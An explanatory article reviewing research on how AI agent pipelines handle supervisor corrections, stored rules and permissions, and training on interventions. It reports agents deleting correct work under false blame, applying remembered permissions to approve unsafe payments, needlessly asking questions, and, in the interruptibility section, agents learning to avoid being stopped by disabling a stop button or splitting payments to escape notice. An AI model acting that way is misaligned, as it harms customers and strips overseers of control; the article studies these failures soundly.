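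The files contained evidence that supported the work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were in a system the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events. In one task, they tried 60 secure connections to a website, all of which worked before the accusation and failed if the agent had removed the site's security certificate from its settings.

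All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so least often, in 12.5% of runs, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 17.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 19.7%. The rate was 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In the website task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the current certificate even though it had identified that it had no replacement and that the removal would disable secure connections.

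The stronger models often cited the evidence in favor of the work and then damaged it. Claude Opus 5 did this in more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then made the change. A language model classified how the agents had used the evidence, and it agreed with experts in 88.3% of the runs the experts checked. The damage rates don't depend on that classification, because they come from the replayed events.

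Agents did more damage when the accusation came from someone in authority than under any other kind of pressure. When it was in the project's standing instructions, they accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. In tasks that involved handing work to other agents, an average of 36% of the later events failed, compared with 12% in tasks where one agent continued a long piece of work. These conditions are all likely in a pipeline, where a supervisor's remark can pass from one agent to the next as an instruction.

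The software around a model can greatly affect how much damage the model does. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding tool, while MiniMax-M3 did less damage in OpenCode. A team would therefore need to test its own combination of model and software.

Whether a supervisor's objections help overall depends on how often they are right. Let w be the share of objections that are right, u the chance that the agent properly carries out a right one, and d the chance that it damages correct work after a wrong one. If repairing a claim is worth as much as damaging one costs, the objections do more good than harm when

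w × u > (1 − w) × d

which rearranges to

w > d / (u + d).

If u is 0.5 and d is 0.2, more than 29% of the objections have to be right. If d is 0.6, the figure rises to 55%. A careful supervisor should easily do better than that, but another agent that objects to everything unusual might not. The calculation leaves out the supervisor's time and the errors the working agent would have fixed itself.

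Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing finished work. The second blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed the request. The third applied the same block only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was accepting blame or overlooking evidence.

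| Safeguard | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Block on destructive actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Block after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The written rule takes the least effort of the three and provided most of the benefit. The blocks left slightly less damage because they could still stop an agent that had accepted the blame.

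Every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues did not measure how often the safeguards would obstruct a valid correction. The evidence rule would let the supervisor correct the $480, because the agent can check the letter. It could get in the way if the customer had phoned to report a second broken chair, since nothing in the file would confirm it. The shop could let the supervisor override the rule by naming the new amount and giving a reason. If the supervisor made only a vague complaint, the agent would then check the claim and reply with what it found, without changing the refund.

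## Corrections carried to later tasks as notes and rules

The supervisor's message "one chair broke, refund $120" can fix the current claim, but it exists only in that session. Unless someone stores it, the intake agent is just as likely to misread the next letter about a broken chair.

The shop could use its corrections to retrain the model, but it is cheaper to store them as text and show them to the agents at the start of later tasks. This helps only if the agents apply each correction to the claims the supervisor had in mind and no others.

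### What a fair test needs

If the shop stores the correction and the intake agent reads the next ten letters correctly, the correction may have helped, or the agent might have read them correctly without it.

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe how their team at Microsoft turned accepted code-review comments into written rules that coding agents load at the start of every session. They tracked nine kinds of mistake and found no repeats in 74 exposures after adding the rules. But no agent worked without the rules for comparison, and the 74 exposures include every later session, even those in which an agent investigated an incident and may have had no chance to make the mistake.

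*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) shows why it matters to compare runs with and without a fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded the mistakes that agents made in a collection of personal documents, then replayed five of them, three times with the fix that had followed and three times without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, it never made the mistake, even without the fix. In the fourth, it left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Other models had made the original mistakes, so a change of model may explain why three of them disappeared, though someone who only counted repeats would have credited the fixes.

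A fair test therefore needs four things:

- *New tasks.* None of the test tasks helped to create or select the stored notes.
- *Frozen memory.* The agent can read its notes during the test but can't change them.
- *No further corrections.* Otherwise the score mixes what the agent learned earlier with what someone is telling it now.
- *A comparison without memory.* The same model does the same tasks with the same tools and budget, but without the notes.

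The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reporting gains and losses separately. Suppose a stored rule corrects 8 of 100 test refunds and spoils 5 that were right without it. Accuracy rises by three percentage points, but five customers are worse off. The cost of creating a rule matters too, and the cost per claim depends on how often the pipeline uses the rule. A rule that takes $5 of the supervisor's time adds 5 cents per claim if it applies to 100 claims, and $5 if it applies to one.

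Direct evidence about corrections is limited because only five of the 108 learning methods in the survey use human judgments such as corrections or review comments. By comparison, 99 use the results of running code.

### Having a rule and following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, first measured how often agents follow a correction that is available to them. They started from 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks and drew the stored rules from the other 123. The tasks had 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, and their descriptions did not mention the preferences. The table shows the average for six models.

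| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope, plus checks | 70.1% |

The researchers call this the access–compliance gap. An agent could retrieve the right memory, or even repeat the rule in its plan, and still leave its temporary files behind. In other cases, it recognized the preference but ranked it below finishing the task.

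Picking out the relevant rules made no difference by itself. The step from 54.0% to 70.1% changed both the form of the rules and the checking, so this test can't separate their effects. The percentages also reflect one person's preferences, and the researchers chose those preferences because they had caused repeated friction.

### How a correction becomes a rule and a check

TellOnce is a layer of software that sits around an existing agent and leaves the model itself unchanged. Suppose the supervisor writes, "Refund $120. From now on, count the broken items in the customer's letter before you set an amount." TellOnce would handle the message in five steps:

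1. *Detection.* A model reads the message alone and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. If in doubt, it assumes so.
2. *Interpretation.* The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user.
3. *Scope.* TellOnce decides whether the requirement should last and where it applies. "Refund $120" concerns only this claim, so it is not stored. "From now on" marks the rest as lasting. If the scope remains unclear, TellOnce creates no rule.
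4. *Merging.* TellOnce compares the requirement with its existing rules and then revises, replaces or adds one. It drops an old requirement only if the user has taken it back.
5. *Checking.* TellOnce writes a check that states when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. Ordinary code handles simple conditions such as a word limit, and a language model judges the rest.

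Before a check goes live, TellOnce writes three to nine test cases for it. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and then the check runs on them. If any result differs, TellOnce revises the check, up to three times. A clear rule without a working check remains advice to the agent.

During later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the rules that seem relevant. It can check the agent's work before the agent takes an action, after it produces a file, and before it delivers its answer. If TellOnce finds a violation, it can block the action or request a revision.

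A check that lacks evidence returns "unknown", which does not block anything. If the check on the payment agent couldn't see the customer's letter, the $480 would still go out. A shop using this system for payments should escalate an "unknown" result to the supervisor.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the steps separately, on 192 instructions they had written in controlled variations. The system correctly declined to store all 48 instructions that concerned a single task, and stored 113 of the 120 that should last. It captured the behavior, scope and trigger correctly for 105 of those 120. Writing checks was harder. In a test with 31 rules, 19 could not be judged from the available evidence, and only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases.

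### Results on new tasks

The main tests meet the first three conditions for a fair test and part of the fourth. Agents first worked through learning tasks, in which a simulated user with a hidden list of preferences corrected them. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. They gave the agents without memory the same tools but did not match the amount of computation, and TellOnce could have the agent revise its work up to three times per question. In ClawArena, the agent works with changing files and information, and in the part of MemoryArena that the researchers used, it plans group trips.

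The table shows the percentage of answers that violated at least one of the user's preferences, averaged over three simulated users. PGMem is the memory system that came closest to TellOnce. The last column gives the ordinary task score, first without memory and then with TellOnce.

| Model and test | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% | 77.4 → 77.2 |
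| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 → 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 74.0 → 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 57.5 → 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 93.3 → 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 53.7 → 53.4 |

The agents followed the user's wishes more closely but did not solve more tasks. Much of the improvement came from showing them the learned rules. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, showing the full set of rules as plain text cut violations from 99.8% to 54.6%. Selecting the relevant rules reduced violations to 49.8%, and the checks reduced them to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, the checks reduced violations by at most 2.7 points.

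The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, ran TellOnce's checks and judged the violations at the end. It may have missed the same violations when scoring as when checking, which would make TellOnce look better than it is. A comparison with 790 moments in five real researchers' sessions showed that the simulated users were good at deciding when to correct the agent, but where a researcher had made a correction, they expressed the same preference only 67% of the time.

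A further test on SWE-Together is more relevant to misreading the number of chairs, which is an error rather than a difference in taste. In these coding tasks, the simulated user supplied information and pointed out problems in the solution. The agents learned from 60 tasks and then worked on 49 new ones. The quality score of their first version was 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36.4 and 37.0 for the same models without memory.

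The first version best measures what carried over, because the user has not yet commented on it. The gains in that version are small, and some may come from extra attempts, since TellOnce could have the agent revise its work twice before delivering it. By the end of the conversation, the score was 0.6 points higher for Luna and 5.4 points higher for Sol.

### Learning from the corrected result

Many corrections don't include the right answer. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 user messages that corrected or clarified something in the SWE-chat coding sessions. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating what the result should be. The supervisor might write only "this refund is too high".

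LiveAsset compares the result before a correction with the result after it. If the assessment agent changes $480 to $120 and cites the price of one chair, the comparison suggests what the supervisor meant. LiveAsset stores an explanation of what the user expects and why, a list of requirements it can check, and any facts the user gave. When a new task resembles the old one, the agent receives this material. A checking model then reads each draft reply and sends it back if it fails an applicable requirement.

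The check happens after the agent's tools have run but before the user sees the reply, which is early enough to correct a written report but too late to stop a payment.

In some of the tests, agents repeated the original task, so those tests don't show whether a correction carries over to new tasks. In these same tests, removing the explanations lowered the share of requirements met by 3 to 14 percentage points, and removing the final checks lowered it by 1 to 9. Corrections may therefore be more useful when the supervisor gives a reason, although LiveAsset inferred many of the reasons itself.

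Two other benchmarks used changed tasks. PAST-Bench covers office work such as sharing notes and answering helpdesk requests. SkillEvolBench includes scheduling and document processing. Its later tasks change the situation, add misleading follow-ups or combine earlier skills. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Memory | PAST-Bench, GPT-6 Luna | PAST-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | SkillEvolBench, GPT-6 Luna | SkillEvolBench, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
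|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 60.1 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Complete earlier conversations | 93.3 | 95.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Written instructions distilled from them | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| Mem0 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| TellOnce | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| LiveAsset | 95.6 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

Memory helped a great deal on PAST-Bench, probably because its later tasks depend on rules that the agent could learn only in the earlier ones. On SkillEvolBench, no method improved the score by more than 6 points, and with GPT-6 Luna, TellOnce scored slightly lower than the agent without memory.

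LiveAsset beat the other methods that process the conversations, but the unprocessed conversations did about as well. With DeepSeek on PAST-Bench, the unprocessed conversations scored 9 points higher than LiveAsset. Summarizing a correction can evidently lose useful information. A shop with thousands of past claims can't show an agent all of them, but it could keep the original exchange with each rule and show both.

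TellOnce and LiveAsset each did best in tests run by its own developers, so the results don't show which is better. Liu and colleagues also used simulated users, who based their corrections on the criteria for the learning tasks. A real supervisor's corrections would be less systematic.

### Permission that spreads

Some corrections tell an agent to check less. On a busy afternoon, the supervisor might answer the tenth question about a small refund with "stop asking me about these". In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how agents later act on such permission.

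In one experiment, agents received 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, using one of six phrasings. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the same model received the note and a higher-stakes simulated task. A judging model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The agent's instructions still told it to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

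In 200 of the later tasks, the agent had a good reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The user had only asked for fewer questions, but the agents also skipped checks that would not have bothered anyone.

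In one example, Sonnet 4.6 deleted some test results and noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, a user asked it to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, which sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten trials without the note, but applied the settings in all ten trials with it.

The permission can spread beyond what the user allowed when the agent writes the note or when it uses it. In the first case, the note covers situations that the user's permission didn't, and the agent follows it in one of them. In the second, the agent applies the note to a situation that neither the note nor the user's permission covers.

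A judging model rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. To isolate overbroad use, the researchers replaced the note with a transcript of the original conversation, which by definition has the right scope. The table shows how often each model acted unsafely on the 200 tasks where it should have asked. Each figure is an average of the published rates for coding and everyday life.

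| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Sonnet 4.6 was much safer with an accurate record than with its own note, but it still acted unsafely in a third of the runs. With Opus 4.8, the two forms of memory were equally harmful. Fable 5 was much less affected. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but they still made it less safe.

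Transcripts did the most harm when the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these runs, whether it had a note or a transcript. A payment agent working through a list of approved refunds is in a similar position.

Other kinds of feedback spread too. When users complained that lenient feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7's notes made it too strict, and it found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. If a supervisor tells the assessment agent to be tougher on doubtful claims, it may start rejecting good ones.

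Liang and colleagues built every later task to lie outside the permission, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The sessions were also short and scripted.

### Telling an agent to escalate less

When a busy supervisor asks for fewer escalations, with good reason, the cost rule says the agents should make more low-stakes decisions alone but still escalate almost as many payments. A note that the supervisor "doesn't want to be asked" stops the agents from escalating either. Asking the agent to hurry can have a similar effect. When the user in the experiment said "you should prioritize speed here" instead, Sonnet 4.6's notes led to unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of later runs.

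The supervisor could write a narrower instruction: "Until Friday, approve refunds under $50 for broken glasses without asking me. Keep asking about everything else." This gives the agent a clear scope to record and should make an overbroad note less likely, but it does not prevent the agent from applying the note too broadly. Notes that the judging model rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Some of those narrower notes probably still went further than the user had, so the transcripts are better evidence, because they had exactly the right scope and the agents still went beyond it.

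Nobody has tested TellOnce or LiveAsset on these high-stakes tasks. TellOnce might avoid some of the harm, because it is designed not to store instructions that apply only once. But about 15% of the rules it selected for a task did not apply when it had 47 stored, and about 30% when it had 497. Such an error does little damage if the rule is about formatting, but a misapplied permission to skip approval could let a wrong payment go out.

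A check can make this worse because it enforces the rule as written. If the stored rule is not to ask the supervisor about refunds, an agent that rightly questions the $480 refund violates it, and the check may push the agent to go ahead.

The limit on payments should therefore not depend on the agents' notes. The orchestrator can hold every refund of $50 or more until the supervisor approves it. Liang and colleagues propose a similar check, which prompts the user before a remembered preference can authorize an irreversible action, but they have not tested it.

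Permissions should also expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it or letting it lapse. Agents that forget everything between tasks avoid this problem. An agent that forgets a permission asks again, which costs $5 of the supervisor's time, but one that forgets a correction may repeat the $480 mistake. A shop could therefore let permissions lapse after a week and keep corrections until a test shows they are no longer needed.

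The shop can test a permission before relying on it by replaying old claims with and without the stored note. With the note, escalations should fall for the small refunds the supervisor mentioned and stay the same for large or unusual ones. Reading the note is not enough, because notes that looked narrow often led to unsafe actions.

The same kind of replay can show which corrections have become unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Over the previous 41 days, the agents' rules had grown from about 4,900 words to 15,100, even after a manual clean-up. The right rule also becomes harder to find as the collection grows. TellOnce found 93% of the rules relevant to a task when its collection had 47 rules, but only 80% when it had 497.

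## Corrections used as training data

Training on corrections changes the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the agent finding and following a stored note. But a bad correction is harder to undo after training, because removing it means returning to an earlier version of the model, while a stored note can be deleted. An agent trained on runs that people interrupted may also learn to avoid the interruption instead of the mistake.

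### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to train a model on human work is behavioral cloning. An expert does the task, and the model learns to choose the same action in the same situation. The shop could train its assessment agent on a thousand claims that an experienced employee had handled. But a careful employee's files would contain few wrong summaries, so the agent would learn very little about how to handle one.

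Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how much this can matter in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss, and the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Its first mistake may lead to a situation the expert never met, where it can go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and cause errors at up to T steps, so the extra loss can reach T²ε.

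Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything after it. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 4. If the expert can keep u to 2, uTε is 0.4. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be harder to learn. If nobody can repair a mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears, so corrections are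 most useful as training data in the stages before the payment.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. When trained only on demonstrations, the learner kept falling off the track however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the learner trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and so gave no example of getting unstuck.

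A third test, on handwriting, is most like a pipeline because the program used its reading of each letter to help read the next. Training with the previous letter always correct gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small, perhaps because the previous letter was only a small part of the input. An assessment agent that receives only the intake agent's summary depends far more on the earlier stage.

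### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger asks the expert for actions while the learner is fully or partly in control. This is awkward for human drivers, who steer by feeling how the car responds. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The person then has sole control until they hand it back, and only their actions during the takeover become new training data.

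The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the learners started from 10,000 examples of human driving and went through five more rounds of training. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds. The researchers suspect the human driver's actions got worse as the learner took more control.

Kelly and colleagues also used a real car with simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples, the car trained by behavioral cloning had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger car had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger car did neither. The researchers acknowledge that this is too little driving to establish a difference.

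The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for predicting when the system was at risk. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed each time the person took over. They set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of those that started below it. A team running a pipeline could likewise use the supervisor's past interventions to decide how much disagreement between agents should trigger an escalation, instead of guessing.

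Kelly and colleagues point out that HG-DAgger needs a person who can recognize danger and react in time. The method learns nothing from mistakes that the person misses.

### Airbnb's feedback loop

Airbnb applied the idea to a language model that suggests replies to its customer support staff. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 workers and more than 5,000 cases. The model searched Airbnb's policies and past cases, then offered two possible replies. While handling the case, the worker gave four kinds of feedback:

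- which reply was better, and by how much
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing

Airbnb used rules and a language model to filter out doubtful feedback. It then retrained the models that find documents, rank them and write replies, tested the new versions and deployed them. An update took weeks, down from three months when people labeled old cases in spreadsheets and a separate labeling tool.

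Zhao and colleagues report that the retrained system had 11.7% higher recall (the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 75 results) than the existing system, and 14.8% higher precision (the share of the top eight results that were relevant). Its helpfulness score was 8.4% higher, and workers' adoption of its suggested replies was 4.5% higher. The researchers also retrained a system on labels from the old offline process, which is a fairer comparison for testing live feedback.

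| Measure | Existing system | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Retraining on offline labels gave about half of the gain in recall, 70% of the gain in precision and 60% of the gain in helpfulness. Compared with the system retrained on those labels, live feedback raised recall by 5.7%, precision by 4.1% and helpfulness by 3.2%. The test cases also came from the live process, which may have favored the models trained on it. There is no such comparison for adoption, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5% came from live feedback.

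Even the smaller gains may come partly from the language-model filter. When the researchers turned it off, recall fell to 0.670, precision to 0.394 and citations to 0.112, the same scores as the system trained on offline labels. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

The pilot is more useful as a guide to which feedback to collect during a case. Workers who noted missing information during the case agreed with reviewers 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who noted it afterwards. For the other three kinds of feedback, waiting made almost no difference. The supervisor of the refund pipeline should therefore record immediately that the file lacked the customer's letter, but can rate the agents' explanations later.

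The replies workers preferred were also a poorer guide than the replies they adopted. Training on preferred replies raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that workers had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but raised the citation score to 0.137.

Feedback that takes less effort to give yields much less usable training data. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for NVIDIA's 30,000 employees, who gave it 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. The researchers traced 26 of these to questions sent to the wrong part of the system. In a sample of 250, they found 10 questions the system had reworded wrongly, and they used four of those as models for 5,000 artificial training examples.

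The system directed questions with 96% accuracy both before and after retraining, but retraining let a model a tenth of the size do the job. Most of the training examples were answers that users had liked. Accuracy on rewording rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the test questions came from the same artificial set.

### Agents that ask needlessly

Some corrections concern the agent's questions instead of its answers. If a customer has only one open order and the intake agent asks which order the claim is about, the supervisor loses time answering a question whose answer is already on file. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, call this over-asking. They studied it in small tasks that gave an agent a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items. Only one item fitted the request in half of the tasks. In the rest, the same wording was ambiguous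 because of the list, so the agent needed to ask.

The method required models that asked too many questions but sometimes acted without asking, and only five of 13 model families did both. Four of the five asked questions about 84% to 90% of the clear requests, while the fifth, Phi-4, asked questions about 36% of them.

A fixed rule with access to the correct item supervised these agents in place of a person. It decided when to intervene and supplied the correction. Two people, one of them the first author, checked samples of its decisions and almost always agreed with them. This supports the rule's decisions in these tasks, but real supervisors, unlike the rule, miss mistakes and write vague corrections.

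The researchers measured the overseer's workload, which they call burden, as

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of tasks, W the number the overseer watched, and I the number of watched tasks in which it intervened. An intervention counts twice as much as watching. If a supervisor watches 80 of 200 claims and intervenes in 15, the burden is (80 + 30) / 200 = 0.55.

In the simulation, the overseer began by watching about half of the tasks. After an intervention it watched every task, then watched less and less as the agent did well. Mistakes in unwatched tasks added nothing to the burden. A needless question counted the same as a wrong action, so in the refund pipeline an unnecessary "Which order?" would count as much as a mistaken $480 payment. The formula measures the supervisor's workload, not the harm to the shop or its customers.

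Zavattari and colleagues compared ways to reduce over-asking, starting with Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased burden in all three repetitions, by 20%, 1% and 11%.

Steering worked much better. This technique changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The researchers used the overseer's interventions to train a small classifier that detected when the model was about to ask. A second classifier detected whether the model's activity marked the request as clear. When the model was about to ask about a request classified as clear, the software shifted the activity toward acting. Across 200 tasks, interventions fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2 in the three repetitions. Failures, including mistakes that nobody observed, fell by 74% to 83%. However, the model acted on ambiguous requests slightly more often,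 for example in 11 instead of 8 out of about 100 cases.

In four of the five model families, internal activity correctly indicated that a request was clear even when the model asked for clarification. Teaching those models to recognize ambiguity would therefore target something that already worked. Only Phi-4 showed signs of real uncertainty when it asked needless questions.

Steering requires extra software whenever the model runs, so the researchers also tried to build the change into the weights. They fine-tuned each model on the overseer's corrections and on the model's own replies from tasks that had gone well. One version changed only the layers where steering had worked, and the other changed all layers. To pass, a trained model had to cut both interventions and burden by at least half, lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions, and drop no more than five points on a test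 of general ability.

| Model | Selected layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 | Passed 0 of 3; lost justified questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed 0 of 1; never asked | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3; lost justified questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3; lost most justified questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

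Training all the layers is the better default, since it passed in 9 of 10 runs outside Qwen. But nobody could have predicted which models would be exceptions. The researchers wrote two rules to predict the outcome, and both failed on new models.

The failures matter more to a supervisor. After training on corrections of needless questions, the gemma model never asked and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. Its training data included tasks in which asking had been right, so adding such examples doesn't guarantee that an agent will still ask when it should. Stored notes had a similar effect when an agent applied a user's "stop asking" about small chores to large payments. A shop that trains its agents to ask less has to test them on claims where they should still ask. If it instead rewards them for finding gaps, as in the HiL-Bench training, it has to test them on complete claims, because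 they could learn to ask needlessly.

### A fault that needed no training

Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study a different fault, in which the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of tasks across three models. The scaffold, the software that assembles what the model sees at each step, caused the fault by leaving out the agent's own earlier question, although it had looked like a defect in the models. Once the scaffold included the question, the repetition stopped in both models the researchers retested.

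Training might have suppressed the repeated questions while leaving the agent without the information it needed. Training can also cause an agent to repeat questions. After all of Qwen's layers were trained on the corrections, it repeated answered questions in 9 to 15 of 100 tasks, even though the scaffold now showed it what it had asked.

Before the shop trains on the $480 mistake, it should check whether the assessment agent saw the customer's letter or only the summary. If the agent saw only the summary, the correction "refund $120" would train it to distrust summaries at random, because nothing in its input shows that only one chair broke. Giving it the letter takes less work than training and fixes the cause.

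### How agents could learn to avoid being stopped

The methods so far train a model to imitate a correction. Reinforcement learning trains it to earn a reward, and an interruption can change how much reward it earns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work earns the robot 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes outside brought in first.

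A capable agent might find other ways to protect its reward, such as disabling the stop button. A payment agent that earns a point for each completed refund would gain from finishing before the supervisor can react, or from splitting a large refund into small ones that attract no attention. If the agent tries either tactic during training, the reward would reinforce it, even if nobody intended that.

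Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. In the long run, it should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's behavior with a fixed set of actions, such as standing still.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values, each an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. After an action earns reward r, they move its value toward

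- r + γ × (the value of the best next action) in Q-learning
- r + γ × (the value of the next action actually taken) in Sarsa

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a completed payment earns 10 points, a stopped one earns nothing, and closing a claim without payment earns 6. The supervisor stops half of the payments. If we ignore the discount factor γ, Q-learning values the step before payment at 10, because paying is the best action available there, even if the supervisor stops it. Sarsa averages the completed and stopped payments to get 5, which is less than 6, so it learns to close claims without paying. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Using the action the agent would have chosen, instead of the one it was forced to take, is a small change that makes Sarsa safely interruptible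 too.

The proofs require the stop signal to fail sometimes during training, because an agent that people always stop in the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The chance that the signal works must approach 100% only gradually. One schedule that meets this requirement sets the chance of failure at 1/log(t) after t steps, so after a million steps about one stop in 14 would still have no effect. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that pays real customers.

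### Several agents that learn from one another's interruptions

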